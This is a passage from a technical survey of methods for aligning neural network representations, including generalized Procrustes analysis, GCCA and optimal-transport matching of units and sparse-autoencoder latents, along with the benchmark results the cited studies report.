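where p is the number of units divided by the number of inputs. Five unrelated networks with ten inputs per unit have a largest eigenvalue of about 2.5, which could look like a direction that two or three networks share. With 100 inputs per unit, it drops to 1.43. With at least as many units as inputs, every eigenvalue typically equals M. As in CCA, shuffling each network's rows separately and refitting gives a threshold for real data.

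The summed projection matrix has one row and one column for every input, so Fu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 inputs would take about 75 gigabytes. Whitening each network's activations, placing the results side by side and taking the singular value decomposition often uses less memory. For five networks of 512 units, this requires a matrix of only 2,560 by 2,560. Reducing each network with PCA first saves more memory but can discard faint shared directions. Fu and colleagues instead alternate between fitting the maps to G and updating G, which resembles the GPA algorithm and avoids building the large matrices.

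### How much joint fitting improves accuracy

Achara and colleagues compared these methods on transcripts of TED talks in ten languages, with a separately trained language model for each language. They took a sentence's activation in one model and used nearest neighbour search to find its translation in another. Without alignment, accuracy was close to zero. The table gives the average share of correct matches and the result for the worst pair of languages. A later part of this section explains the correction in the last row.

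| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | Worst pair of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 0.571 | 0.471 | 0.430 | 0.230 |
| GPA | 0.572 | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| GCCA | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.487 | 0.288 |
| GPA with correction | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.314 |

Fitting the networks together with GPA improves accuracy over separate rotations by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on average, but it makes the maps cycle-consistent without lowering accuracy. Allowing general linear maps helps far more, with GCCA scoring over five points higher than GPA.

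Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, report a much larger advantage for GPA. They compared five language models with 1 to 2 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2, OLMo and Mamba. The first four are transformers, and Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses the text it has read into a fixed-size state. The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short texts and averaged each model's final-layer activations over each text's tokens. They then tested whether they could use a held-out text's activation in one model to retrieve the same text from 32 candidates in another.

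GPA succeeded 90.7% of the time on the first set and 92.8% on the second, compared with 81.6% and 85.4% for pairwise linear maps. Guessing would succeed 3.1% of the time.

This comparison changes both the type of map and whether the models are aligned jointly, because the pairwise maps were unrestricted regressions rather than rotations. A regression between two models with 2,048 units has about 4.2 million free parameters, and each fit used 128 texts. GPA first reduced every model to 100 dimensions with PCA, so each of its rotations had only 4,950 free parameters. Its advantage may come mostly from using simpler maps on a small sample. Achara and colleagues' results, which compare rotations with rotations, support this explanation. Fitting a separate rotation to each pair of the five models, after the same PCA, would show whether it is correct.

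Joint fitting can help more when two networks correspond poorly. Achara and colleagues tested this with a simple form of stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another. They trained a linear probe to classify pictures from one network's activations, then applied it to a second network's activations after mapping them. To create a weak pair, they replaced 85% of two networks' training images with edge drawings. A direct rotation between the two worked poorly. As they added networks trained on ordinary photographs and refitted GPA, the probe's accuracy across the weak pair rose steadily. This is likely because each weak network was easier to match to an average of several good networks than to the other weak one.

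Small differences in accuracy between GPA and pairwise rotation should be treated with caution. Achara and colleagues also compared the two methods when the shared space contained only two networks. Both methods then minimise the same quantity, so they should give the same map. Yet GPA's accuracy was 0.719, against 0.699 for pairwise rotation, with half of the images replaced by edge drawings, and 0.670 against 0.630 with three quarters replaced. These gaps of two to four points presumably come from details of the computation, and they are larger than GPA's advantage in the language test.

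The practical benefit is clearer when networks arrive over time, because a researcher can keep G and the existing maps fixed and fit one new rotation for each added network. Achara and colleagues started with ten image networks and added ten more this way. Accuracy averaged 0.002 below that of a full refit. In a separate timing test, adding one network took about 5% of the time of a full refit.

### What GCCA gains and loses

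GCCA gives better retrieval, but it stretches and discards directions, so it does not preserve the distances within each network. Chanda and Madiraju (2026) measured both effects in *MOSAIC* on pathology models, which turn images of stained tissue into activation vectors. They mapped the models into a shared 64-dimensional space and tested them on held-out image patches.

| Measure | GPA | GCCA |
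|---|---|---|
| Correct patch retrieved from 5,000 candidates | 0.604 | 0.997 |
| Average cosine between matched patches | 0.670 | 0.962 |

GPA was the best of the five methods tested at preserving the original activations. Reconstructions from the shared space explained 58.8% of their variance, and 74.4% of each patch's nearest neighbours stayed the same. On a more varied group of models, retrieval scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.947 for GCCA and from 0.288 to 0.417 for GPA, depending on the tissue collection and magnification.

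Using rotations probably accounts for only part of GPA's deficit. Before applying GPA, Chanda and Madiraju used PCA to reduce each model, which had between 512 and 2,560 units, separately to its 64 directions of greatest variance. If a shared direction had high variance in one model and low variance in another, PCA could remove it from the second. GCCA could choose its 64 directions from the full activations.

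Results from a simpler baseline, joint PCA, support this interpretation. Joint PCA places all the models' columns side by side, finds the directions of greatest variance in the combined matrix, and fits a regression from each model to them. It does not maximise correlation, yet its retrieval on the varied group was only two to three points below GCCA's. Choosing the shared directions jointly may therefore matter more than the exact criterion. The language test gives a fairer estimate of how much performance is lost by restricting the alignment to rotations, because all ten models had the same width and needed no PCA.

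A shared space can give high retrieval while omitting some of what a network represents, because a few dozen well-matched directions can be enough to identify one patch among 5,000. When Chanda and Madiraju translated activations through the shared space into another model's space, they retrieved the right patch 47.0% of the time. When they returned the activations to the model they came from, they succeeded only 80.7% of the time, so the 64-dimensional shared space accounts for part of the loss.

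The loss also appeared in medical predictions. Chanda and Madiraju used the GCCA space to predict mutations and measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compared with the best single model, AUC fell for TP53 in lung and colon cancer, but rose from about 0.55 to 0.63 for the gene GATA3 in breast cancer and from about 0.61 to 0.69 for PIK3CA in colon cancer. A plausible explanation for the losses is that some useful signals are specific to one model, and a space built from what the models share tends to discard them.

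GCCA may also depend more on correct pairings than GPA does. Achara and colleagues took three languages at a time and shuffled 75% of the training sentences in each language independently, which left only about one sentence in 16 correctly paired between any two languages. On correctly paired test sentences, GCCA's accuracy fell more than GPA's, with or without the correction. This could be because whitening is sensitive to noise.

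This difference did not appear in another experiment, in which Achara and colleagues aligned ten image, text and speech models and corrupted the pairings for five of them. Raising the corruption from 25% to 75% reduced retrieval accuracy from 0.296 to 0.110 for GCCA and from 0.266 to 0.091 for GPA. Both methods lost about the same share of their accuracy, and GCCA remained ahead.

### Correcting the rotated space

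Achara and colleagues tried to combine GPA's stable reference space with GCCA's better retrieval. Their method, geometry-corrected Procrustes alignment, first fits GPA and scales every rotated activation to length 1. For each input, it averages these vectors over the networks and scales the average to length 1, which gives a consensus direction c. It then trains one small neural network T, shared by all the aligned networks, to move each rotated activation u towards c. The loss for one activation is

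$$\big(1-T(u)\cdot c\big)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ 1-T(u)\cdot u-\tau\big).$$

The first term is small when the corrected vector points along the consensus. The second penalises corrections that move the vector further than a tolerance τ from its original direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At test time, T requires only one network's activation.

The corrected version had the highest average in the language test, 0.503 against 0.487 for GCCA. Over ten repetitions with different random seeds, it averaged 0.502 (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.505), so random variation in training T does not explain the lead. The gains were larger for some difficult pairs. Matching spoken captions from the speech model HuBERT to pictures in the image model DINOv2 succeeded 14–15% of the time with the pairwise and GPA baselines and 29% after correction.

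The correction fails when the consensus is poor. With only two networks, it lowered accuracy from 0.719 to 0.643 when half of the images were edge drawings, and from 0.670 to 0.568 when three quarters were. T learned to move activations towards the average of two badly matched vectors, which is a poor target. When Achara and colleagues added enough networks trained on ordinary photographs, the corrected version became more accurate than plain GPA.

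It also gives up exact cycle consistency. A direct translation from A to C applies T once, but a translation through B applies it twice:

$$T(xQ_A)\,Q_C^{\top}\quad\text{against}\quad T\big(T(xQ_A)\big)\,Q_C^{\top}.$$

The two agree only if a second application of T changes nothing.

Despite the penalty, the correction changes the space considerably. In the language test, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 518 to 321. In the settings Achara and colleagues examined, the 25 strongest directions before correction overlapped with the 25 strongest after it by at most about 0.05. A probe or steering vector built in the GPA space may therefore not work in the corrected one.

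Karakasis and Saad warn that flexible transformations can create artificial agreement between data sets. The correction trains activations to agree, so a high cosine similarity afterwards is weak evidence that the networks were similar beforehand. The retrieval gains on held-out data show that the corrected space is useful for matching inputs, but whether the networks share features is better judged by measuring their similarity before the correction.

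### Limits of the five-model space

In Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, GPA was better than pairwise linear maps at the final layer but much worse between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models, where it retrieved the right text 26–40% of the time, compared with 56–67% for the linear maps. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the models' middle layers differ too much from one another for rotations to align them.

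The distribution of variance may explain part of this result. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two directions held 98–99.8% of the variance, while in Mamba the top two held only 10–20%. A rotation cannot make sets of points with such different shapes coincide. Even between two transformers, the dominant directions could obscure the lower-variance ones that distinguish one text from another. Applying GCCA to the same activations would help show whether the middle layers lack shared directions or only scale them differently.

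The final-layer space also depended on the type of text. Gabriel and colleagues fitted it to eight categories of prose, then tested it on ten new texts of each of several other types, where guessing would have succeeded 10% of the time.

| Type of new text | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commands | 0.90 |
| Lists | 0.90 |
| Ordinary prose with many numbers | 0.81 |
| Mathematical expressions | 0.30 |
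| Dense symbolic notation | 0.24 |

Symbols seem to cause the difficulty, rather than numbers or unfamiliar sentence forms, though ten texts per type is a small sample. Some failures may come from the choice of fitting texts. When Gabriel and colleagues added code and non-English text to the fit, accuracy on new examples of those two categories rose from 0.45 to 0.84, and accuracy on the original categories fell by only 0.02. They did not run the same test for mathematical notation.

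Similarities between categories of text at first seemed to match closely across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.914. But every model placed code and non-English text far from everything else, which inflated the figure. Without those two categories the correlation was 0.808, and randomly shuffling the category labels still gave 0.627 on average. The remaining evidence was marginal (p ≈ 0.048), so Gabriel and colleagues relied on comparisons of individual texts instead. A text had the same nearest neighbour in two models 32% of the time on the first set and 41% on the second, compared with less than 1% by chance.

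A question's position in the shared space also seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. Neighbouring questions had the same outcome 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, Pythia had answered none of the 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of the 24 factual ones, so separating arithmetic from factual questions would be enough to predict most outcomes. Among factual questions alone, the figure was 83.3%, against 77.3% by chance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pythia got only three of those questions wrong, so the test could easily have missed a weak signal.

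Gabriel and colleagues also tried using the space to route each question to the model most likely to answer it. A simple classifier identified a question's category 97.9% of the time, but it chose the same model for every category. Either Qwen2.5 or SmolLM2 had the highest score on simple questions, questions of mixed difficulty, multi-step reasoning and recall of paired items. Routing never improved on using the strongest model for everything. This result is weak evidence about the quality of the alignment, because even a perfect router cannot gain much when the same models are best at every task.

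## Matching individual features by optimal transport

A rotation or a canonical correlation usually pairs a unit in one network with a combination of units in the other. To match individual neurons or latents, researchers compare every unit in one network with every unit in the other, then choose matches from the resulting table. The methods differ in how many matches a unit may have and whether it must have any.

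### The table of similarities

Each row of the table stands for a unit in the first network and each column for a unit in the second. The entry in row j and column k is usually the correlation between the two units' responses to the same inputs:

$$C_{jk}=x_j\cdot y_k .$$

Here x<sub>j</sub> and y<sub>k</sub> are the two units' columns of activations, centred and scaled to length 1. The four-input matrix X and its rotated copy give this table.

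| | First rotated unit | Second rotated unit |
|---|---|---|
| First unit of X | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Second unit of X | −0.45 | 0.45 |

SAE latents are never negative and are zero on most inputs, so some studies skip the centring and use co-activation instead:

$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}} .$$

The h's are the latents' activations, and E is the average over inputs. Co-activation is 0 if two latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. It is close to the correlation when both latents are rare, but it overstates the similarity of frequent ones. Two unrelated latents that each fire at a constant strength on a quarter of the inputs have a correlation of 0 and a co-activation of 0.25.

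Both measures need paired inputs but no shared coordinates, so they work for networks of different widths and need no prior rotation. The difficulty is the table's size, since two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each produce about 1.07 billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Matching the latents can take much longer than filling the table.

| Method | Rule | Work for n units per network | Typical error |
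|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | each unit takes its most similar partner | n² | many units choose the same partner |
| One-to-one assignment | every unit has exactly one partner | about n³ | false pairs; split features lose a part |
| Soft matching | every unit must give away all its mass, in portions if necessary | about n³ log n | false pairs; extra units lower the score |
| Partial matching | only a share s of the mass needs a partner | about n³ log n for each s | the result depends on s |
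| Entropy-regularised transport | all mass needs a partner, with a penalty on concentrated plans | n² per round | mass leaks to unrelated units |

Doubling the number of latents multiplies n³ by eight. Keeping only each latent's 50 most similar candidates cuts the table to 1.6 million entries, but it may then be impossible to give every latent its own partner.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

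Nearest-neighbour matching can give different results in the two directions. When each unit of X is matched to its most correlated unit in the rotated copy, the correlations are 0.89 and 0.45, which average 0.67. In the other direction, both rotated units match X's first unit, and the average is 0.89 even though X's second unit is left unmatched.

Wide networks make this worse because they contain more candidate matches. Khosla and Williams give an example with two networks of three units each, A and B, that have nothing in common, and a third network of six units that contains copies of both. The nearest-neighbour score is 1 between the wide network and either A or B, but 0 between A and B. Allowing each unit in the wide network to be used only once doesn't help, because the wide network has a separate copy of every unit in A and B.

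One-to-one assignment requires two sets of equal size and pairs their members to maximize total similarity. A greedy method, which repeatedly takes the most similar remaining pair, can miss the best assignment. Suppose latent 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with candidates A and B, and latent 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. The greedy method pairs latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B, for a total of 1.0. The best assignment pairs latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A, for a total of 1.6, so the best assignment may not include the most similar pair.

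The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying all n! pairings. Khosla and Williams explain why an efficient solution exists. A pairing can be written as a table P with a 1 for each chosen pair and 0 elsewhere, so that every row and column sums to 1. Suppose the entries can also be fractions between 0 and 1, with the same row and column sums. The total similarity is a linear function of P, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the region of allowed tables. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners are exactly the tables of zeros and ones. The problem with fractions is easier to solve, and at least one of its best solutions is therefore a one-to-one pairing.

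The average correlation over the best pairs is the one-to-one score. For the three copies of X it gives:

| Copy of X | Rows of the correlation table | Best pairing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | (0, 1), (1, 0) | crossed | 1 |
| Space rotated by 45° | (0.89, 0.89), (−0.45, 0.45) | same order | 0.67 |
| Second unit tripled | (1, 0), (0, 1) | same order | 1 |

Procrustes gave scores of 1, 1 and 0.87. Stretching single units lowers the Procrustes score but doesn't change the one-to-one correlation. The rotation lowers the one-to-one correlation but doesn't change the Procrustes score. Superposition also lowers the one-to-one correlation when two networks mix the same features differently.

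A one-to-one assignment gives every unit a partner, even units that have no counterpart. If each dictionary has 1,000 latents that are unique to it, the algorithm will pair them with whatever latents are left over, so it is worth checking each pair's similarity before treating the pair as a match.

The same two steps work with other measures of similarity. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses hashing to reduce each neuron to a compact signature of the input regions where it is active, then solves the assignment problem on the distances between signatures.

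### Soft matching for sets of unequal size

As the first section explained, soft matching divides a mass of 1 equally among the units of each network. If the networks have n<sub>x</sub> and n<sub>y</sub> units, the transport plan P is the solution of

$$\max_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{j,k}P_{jk}C_{jk}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_kP_{jk}=\frac{1}{n_x},\quad \sum_jP_{jk}=\frac{1}{n_y} .$$

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) interprets the score as the expected correlation of a randomly drawn pair of units. The entries of P sum to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of drawing each pair.

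In Khosla and Williams's example, each unit of A has a mass of 1/3 and each unit of the wide network has a mass of 1/6. A unit of A can send half its mass to its copy, with which it has a correlation of 1. The other half must go to unrelated units, so the score is 0.5. This removes the contradiction between the nearest-neighbour scores. The related soft-matching distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks close to a third cannot be arbitrarily far from each other.

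But a score of 0.5 is ambiguous. Here, the wide network contains everything in A, plus as much again. Two networks of equal width that share only half of their units would also score 0.5, as would two networks in which every pair of partners correlates at 0.5. Telling these cases apart requires the individual entries of the plan.

Studies use the name "soft matching" for two different scores. Khosla and Williams average the correlations between individual partners. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) correlates each unit with the sum of its partners, weighted by the plan. Suppose a unit is the sum of two uncorrelated partners with equal variance, and the plan divides the unit's mass equally between them. Each partner correlates with the unit at 0.71, so the first score is 0.71, but the second is 1.

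Khosla and Williams used this score when they found that units recur across networks more than chance would predict. They gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation, recalculating the score at each step. The score fell steadily for two ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different seeds, in both early and late layers. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with a different architecture, VGG16, or compared networks trained on different collections of images. An arbitrary basis would not have produced this decline. They tested only convolutional networks, so the result does not show whether the same is true of a transformer's residual stream.

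### Matching layers as well as units

The same idea can pair layers when two networks differ in depth. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) first run soft matching on the units of every pair of layers, one from each model, and record the transport cost. They then use these costs in a second transport problem, whose solution divides each layer's mass among the layers of the other model.

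Shah and Khosla tested this on six pairs of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. They averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of 2,552 prompts, fitted the plans on 80% of the prompts and used one model to reconstruct the other's unit activations on the rest. The reconstructions correlated with the real activations at 0.383 to 0.558, depending on the pair, compared with 0.346 to 0.524 when only the best layer was chosen each time. The plans also matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late layers, although the method doesn't require this.

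Much of the improvement in accuracy probably comes from averaging over several layers. In a control where Shah and Khosla shuffled the matching of layers but kept the matching of units, the correlations were still 0.374 to 0.513, higher than those for the single best layer in four of the six pairs. Matching the right layers adds only about 0.01 to 0.05 to the correlation.

### Leaving units unmatched

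Partial matching relaxes the rule that every unit needs a partner. In the version by Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, each unit may give away at most its share of the mass, and the total must equal a chosen number s between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_kP_{jk}\le\frac{1}{n_x},\qquad \sum_jP_{jk}\le\frac{1}{n_y},\qquad \sum_{j,k}P_{jk}=s .$$

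In practice, the solver adds dummy units to absorb the remaining mass, then discards the mass assigned to them. Units whose row or column of P contains almost no mass count as unmatched.

The result depends on s. Lowering s lets the solver drop the worst matches first, so the average correlation among the remaining pairs tends to rise even if the networks have little in common. Kapoor and colleagues solve the problem for a range of values, plot the cost against the share left out, and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. They warn that this method fails when the curve is smooth, and that a choice at either end of the range is a sign of failure. In that case, they suggest summarising the whole curve.

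The first test of the method used two artificial networks with 120 and 190 units. In each network, 100 units had a real counterpart in the other, and the rest were noise. The bend was at s = 0.47, and the plan excluded the noise. This value of s is slightly too strict, because each unit in the larger network holds 1/190 of the mass, so the 100 real pairs could carry 100/190, or about 0.53.

In a second simulation, a reference network had 100 units. Candidate A had counterparts of all 100 plus 60 noise units, and candidate B had 100 units, 80 of them counterparts of reference units.

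| Score with the reference network | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

Soft matching ranks B above A because its mass constraints let only 100/160 (0.625) of A's mass go to real counterparts, compared with 0.8 of B's. Kapoor and colleagues call A the correct choice because it shares more signal with the reference. That is reasonable when the extra units are noise, as they often are in brain recordings. But trained networks have no measurement noise, and A's 60 extra units may be features that the reference lacks. In that case A is less similar in one respect, so a partial score is hard to interpret without the value of s.

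Partial matching is also a quick way to find the units that match best. Kapoor and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different seeds. At each step, the search tried removing each unit in turn, recalculated the whole soft matching each time, and dropped the unit that mattered least. Removing the units that partial matching left out gave almost the same alignment as removing those the search chose, at early, middle and late layers. A shortcut that ran soft matching only once and kept the units with the highest correlations under that plan did much worse, as the false pairs had already distorted the plan.

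To see what the matched units respond to, Kapoor and colleagues generated images that excite each unit as strongly as possible. In their examples, the best-matched 10% of units have nearly identical images in the two networks, and the worst-matched 10% have clearly different ones. This is a useful check because the generated images were not used to match the units, but a handful of examples is too few to give an error rate. They also repeated the rotation test and found that a random rotation lowered the score at every value of s and in every convolutional layer, so even the best-matched units share axes and not just a subspace.

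In the closest thing to a test with known answers, Kapoor and colleagues used brain scans. They pooled voxels (small volumes of tissue) from two visual areas, matched them between two people, and measured precision, or how often both members of a pair came from the same area. Partial matching scored at least as high as soft matching for all 15 combinations of areas. In 11 of them it kept at least 95% of the mass, and precision rose by 0.01 or less in all but one of those 11. The large gains involved leaving out many voxels. For one combination, precision rose from 0.833 to 0.971, but only 42% of the voxels contributed. Simply discarding voxels with unreliable responses did better than partial matching in 8 of the 15 combinations.

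### When one feature becomes two

Partial matching allows a unit to have no partner, but SAEs often pose the opposite problem, in which a latent needs two. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens of French text. In a second dictionary, one latent fires on 64 of those tokens and another on the remaining 36, also at strength 1. Their co-activations with the original latent are

$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{100\times 64}}=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{36}{\sqrt{100\times 36}}=0.6 .$$

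One-to-one assignment pairs the original with the larger part and leaves the smaller part with an unrelated partner or none. Soft matching has the same problem if the dictionaries are the same size, since it then reduces to one-to-one assignment. A nearest-neighbour search from the second dictionary would match both parts to the original, but it would not show how much of the original each part accounts for.

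Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, solve this by giving latents unequal masses. Each latent's mass is proportional to its energy, which is its mean squared activation when all decoder directions are scaled to length 1. In the example, the original latent has an energy of 100 and the two parts have 64 and 36. For these three latents alone, the only plan that satisfies the constraints assigns 64% of the original to the first part and 36% to the second. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this holds for any such split, and that the co-activation of each part is the square root of its share of the energy.

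A perfect split still looks like a difference in the total score. They use the cost

$$c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk}),$$

which runs from 0 to 2. The two parts have costs of 0.4 and 0.8, so the total is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.544, although the two parts together carry exactly the same information as the original.

The plan can also reveal absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for all city names and a separate one for Paris. In a second dictionary, the city latent does not activate on Paris, and the Paris latent encodes both "city" and "Paris". If Paris accounts for 20% of the first city latent's energy, the optimal plan sends 20% of that latent's mass to the second dictionary's Paris latent. A one-to-one assignment would pair the two city latents, at a similarity of 0.89, and the two Paris latents, at 1, without showing that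 the second Paris latent had absorbed part of the city latent.

These answers are clear only because the examples look at a few latents in isolation. In a full dictionary, thousands of latents compete for the same mass, and the transport plan must assign all of a latent's mass even if that latent has no counterpart. A large share therefore does not prove a good match. Suvorikova and colleagues also define a stricter quantity, the share of a latent's mass that goes to partners above a chosen minimum similarity. In the French example, this share is 100% for a minimum of 0.6 but only 64% for 0.7.

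### Entropy-regularised transport and Sinkhorn iteration

Exact transport is slow for large dictionaries, and a small change in the costs can make the best plan jump from one set of partners to another. Entropy regularisation helps with both problems by adding a penalty for concentrated plans. With masses a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> for the latents of the two dictionaries, the problem becomes

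$$\min_P\ \sum_{j,k}P_{jk}c_{jk}+\varepsilon\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\ln\frac{P_{jk}}{a_jb_k},$$

where the rows of P must still sum to a<sub>j</sub> and the columns to b<sub>k</sub>. The second sum is smallest when every latent spreads its mass over all targets in proportion to their size, and ε sets how strongly it pulls the plan in that direction. The solution always has the form

$$P_{jk}=u_j\,e^{-c_{jk}/\varepsilon}\,v_k ,$$

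so the only unknowns are one factor u<sub>j</sub> per row and one factor v<sub>k</sub> per column. Sinkhorn iteration finds them as follows:

1. Fill a table with the values e<sup>−c/ε</sup>.
2. Multiply each row by the factor that makes it sum to a<sub>j</sub>.
3. Multiply each column by the factor that makes it sum to b<sub>k</sub>, which slightly disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of sums are correct.

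For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, each round takes a few billion simple operations, which graphics cards handle well. Smaller values of ε generally need more rounds.

The price is blur. Every pair of latents receives some mass, however dissimilar the two are. To see how much, compare a dictionary of n equally heavy latents with an exact copy of itself, and suppose that no two latents ever fire together. Each latent then has one partner at cost 0 and n − 1 wrong ones at cost 2. The share of mass that reaches the right partner is

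$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2/\varepsilon}} .$$

With ε = 0.3, this is 93% for 64 latents but only 20% for 3,072. With ε = 0.1, it is over 99.99% in both cases. A value of ε that works for a small dictionary can therefore ruin the comparison of larger ones.

Real latents overlap, which makes the blur worse. Suvorikova and colleagues measured it on SAEs with 64 latents, trained from different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model that writes children's stories.

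| ε | Mass that stays on the same latent when an SAE is compared with itself | Effective number of partners per latent in another SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 69% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 21% | 39.3 |

When a dictionary is matched to itself at ε = 0.10, the share that stays on the same latent is 77–81% for larger SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, but only 28–29% for those trained on Pythia-160M. A plan that can't match Pythia's latents to themselves is of little use for matching them to latents in another dictionary. Matching a dictionary to itself is a sensible way to choose ε and takes one extra run.

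Making ε very small brings back the instability. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if no cost changes by more than δ, at most a fraction δ/ε of the mass moves. For cost errors of up to 0.01, this bound is 10% of the mass at ε = 0.10 but 33% at ε = 0.03.

### How far the answer depends on the measure

Suvorikova and colleagues applied several methods to the same five TinyStories-1M SAEs. The table gives the average similarity over all pairs of SAEs on stories about families, with transport costs converted back to similarities.

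| Similarity measure | Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | one-to-one | 0.41 |
| Decoder cosine | nearest neighbour | 0.44 |
| Correlation | one-to-one | 0.48 |
| Co-activation | one-to-one | 0.57 |
| Co-activation | nearest neighbour | 0.62 |
| Co-activation | energy-weighted transport, no regularisation | 0.64 |
| Co-activation | energy-weighted transport, ε = 0.30 | 0.47 |

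Some of these differences are artefacts. Each SAE activates 16 of its 64 latents on every token, and this frequent firing helps explain why co-activation is higher than correlation. The drop from 0.64 to 0.47 comes entirely from regularisation.

The gap between decoders and activations is more fundamental. Only 1% of latents had a nearest neighbour above 0.7 by decoder cosine, compared with 29% by co-activation. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither measure constrains the other, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, for instance if one fires on weak signals along that direction and the other on strong ones. They can also fire on exactly the same inputs but have perpendicular decoder directions, with each supplying half of a combined signal.

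A third option is to compare how removing each latent changes the model's output. If the output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of two latents' effects is their co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their decoder directions after both are mapped to the output. Latents that rarely fire together therefore cannot have similar effects by this measure. The cosine in the output can also differ greatly from the one in activation space. For example, Suvorikova and colleagues construct two nearly parallel decoder directions with opposite effects.

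The transport plan can also match nearly all of one latent's mass to only part of another's. Latent 21 in one SAE and latent 13 in another both respond most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On held-out family stories, with ε = 0.10, the plan sends 98.75% of latent 21's mass to latent 13, but this makes up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass. Latent 13 has about 1.8 times as much mass as latent 21, and the rest comes from other latents. Reporting either percentage alone as the strength of the match would be misleading.

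### How far it depends on the inputs

The masses and co-activations are averages over a set of texts, so the plan can change when the texts do. The average cost between the TinyStories-1M SAEs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. The gap is only 2.6%, but it appeared for all 190 pairs when Suvorikova and colleagues trained 20 SAEs. About 64% of the gap came from changes in the masses and 36% from changes in the costs. When all latents had equal masses, there was no clear difference between the two sets of stories.

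The gap did not generalise to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or a larger TinyStories model, none of which showed a reliable difference in average cost between the two topics with ten seeds each. Individual matches were less stable than these averages suggest. Across the seven combinations of model and SAE width, between 55 and 91 of 120 tested shares changed significantly from one topic to the other. Anyone testing whether two particular latents correspond should therefore check the match on more than one kind of text.

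Energy weighting also concentrates the comparison on very few latents. In the three larger models, between 2 and 16 latents out of 3,072 or 6,144 accounted for half of the total energy. These fired in most documents, often on punctuation and common function words. Equal weighting has the opposite problem, since a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as any other. Energy weighting is suited to measuring how much of the reconstruction two dictionaries share, and equal weighting to measuring how many latents they share.

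The rare latents contribute more to the disagreement than their share of the energy. In the larger models, latents that together held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost. Their matches are also the hardest to measure. In a simulation where one influential type of document made up 0.5% of the data, 145 of 200 samples of 64 documents included none of that type. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in only 27.5% of these samples, compared with 93.5% of samples of 4,096 documents.

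### Comparing the contexts that activate a feature

All of these methods treat two latents as different if they fire on different tokens, even when the tokens mean nearly the same thing. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport at a different level to allow for this. They match latents from different layers of the same language model, and transport mass between the contexts in which two latents fire. The procedure for comparing a latent from layer A with one from layer B has four steps:

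1. Find the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly.
2. Give each token a weight proportional to the latent's activation there, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Represent all the tokens, for both latents, by the model's activation vectors at layer A.
4. Calculate the cheapest way to move one weighted set of vectors onto the other.

The transport cost in the last step is the distance between the latents, called a Wasserstein distance. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same number doesn't change this distance. Each latent is then matched with its nearest neighbour, so several latents can still have the same match. The distances could instead be used to find a one-to-one matching or a transport plan.

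Cao and colleagues compared this with methods that use decoder directions. For 100 latents per test, a language model described each latent and its match, then judged whether the two descriptions were similar.

| Model and layers | Matches judged similar, by contexts | By the best decoder method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% |
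| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% |

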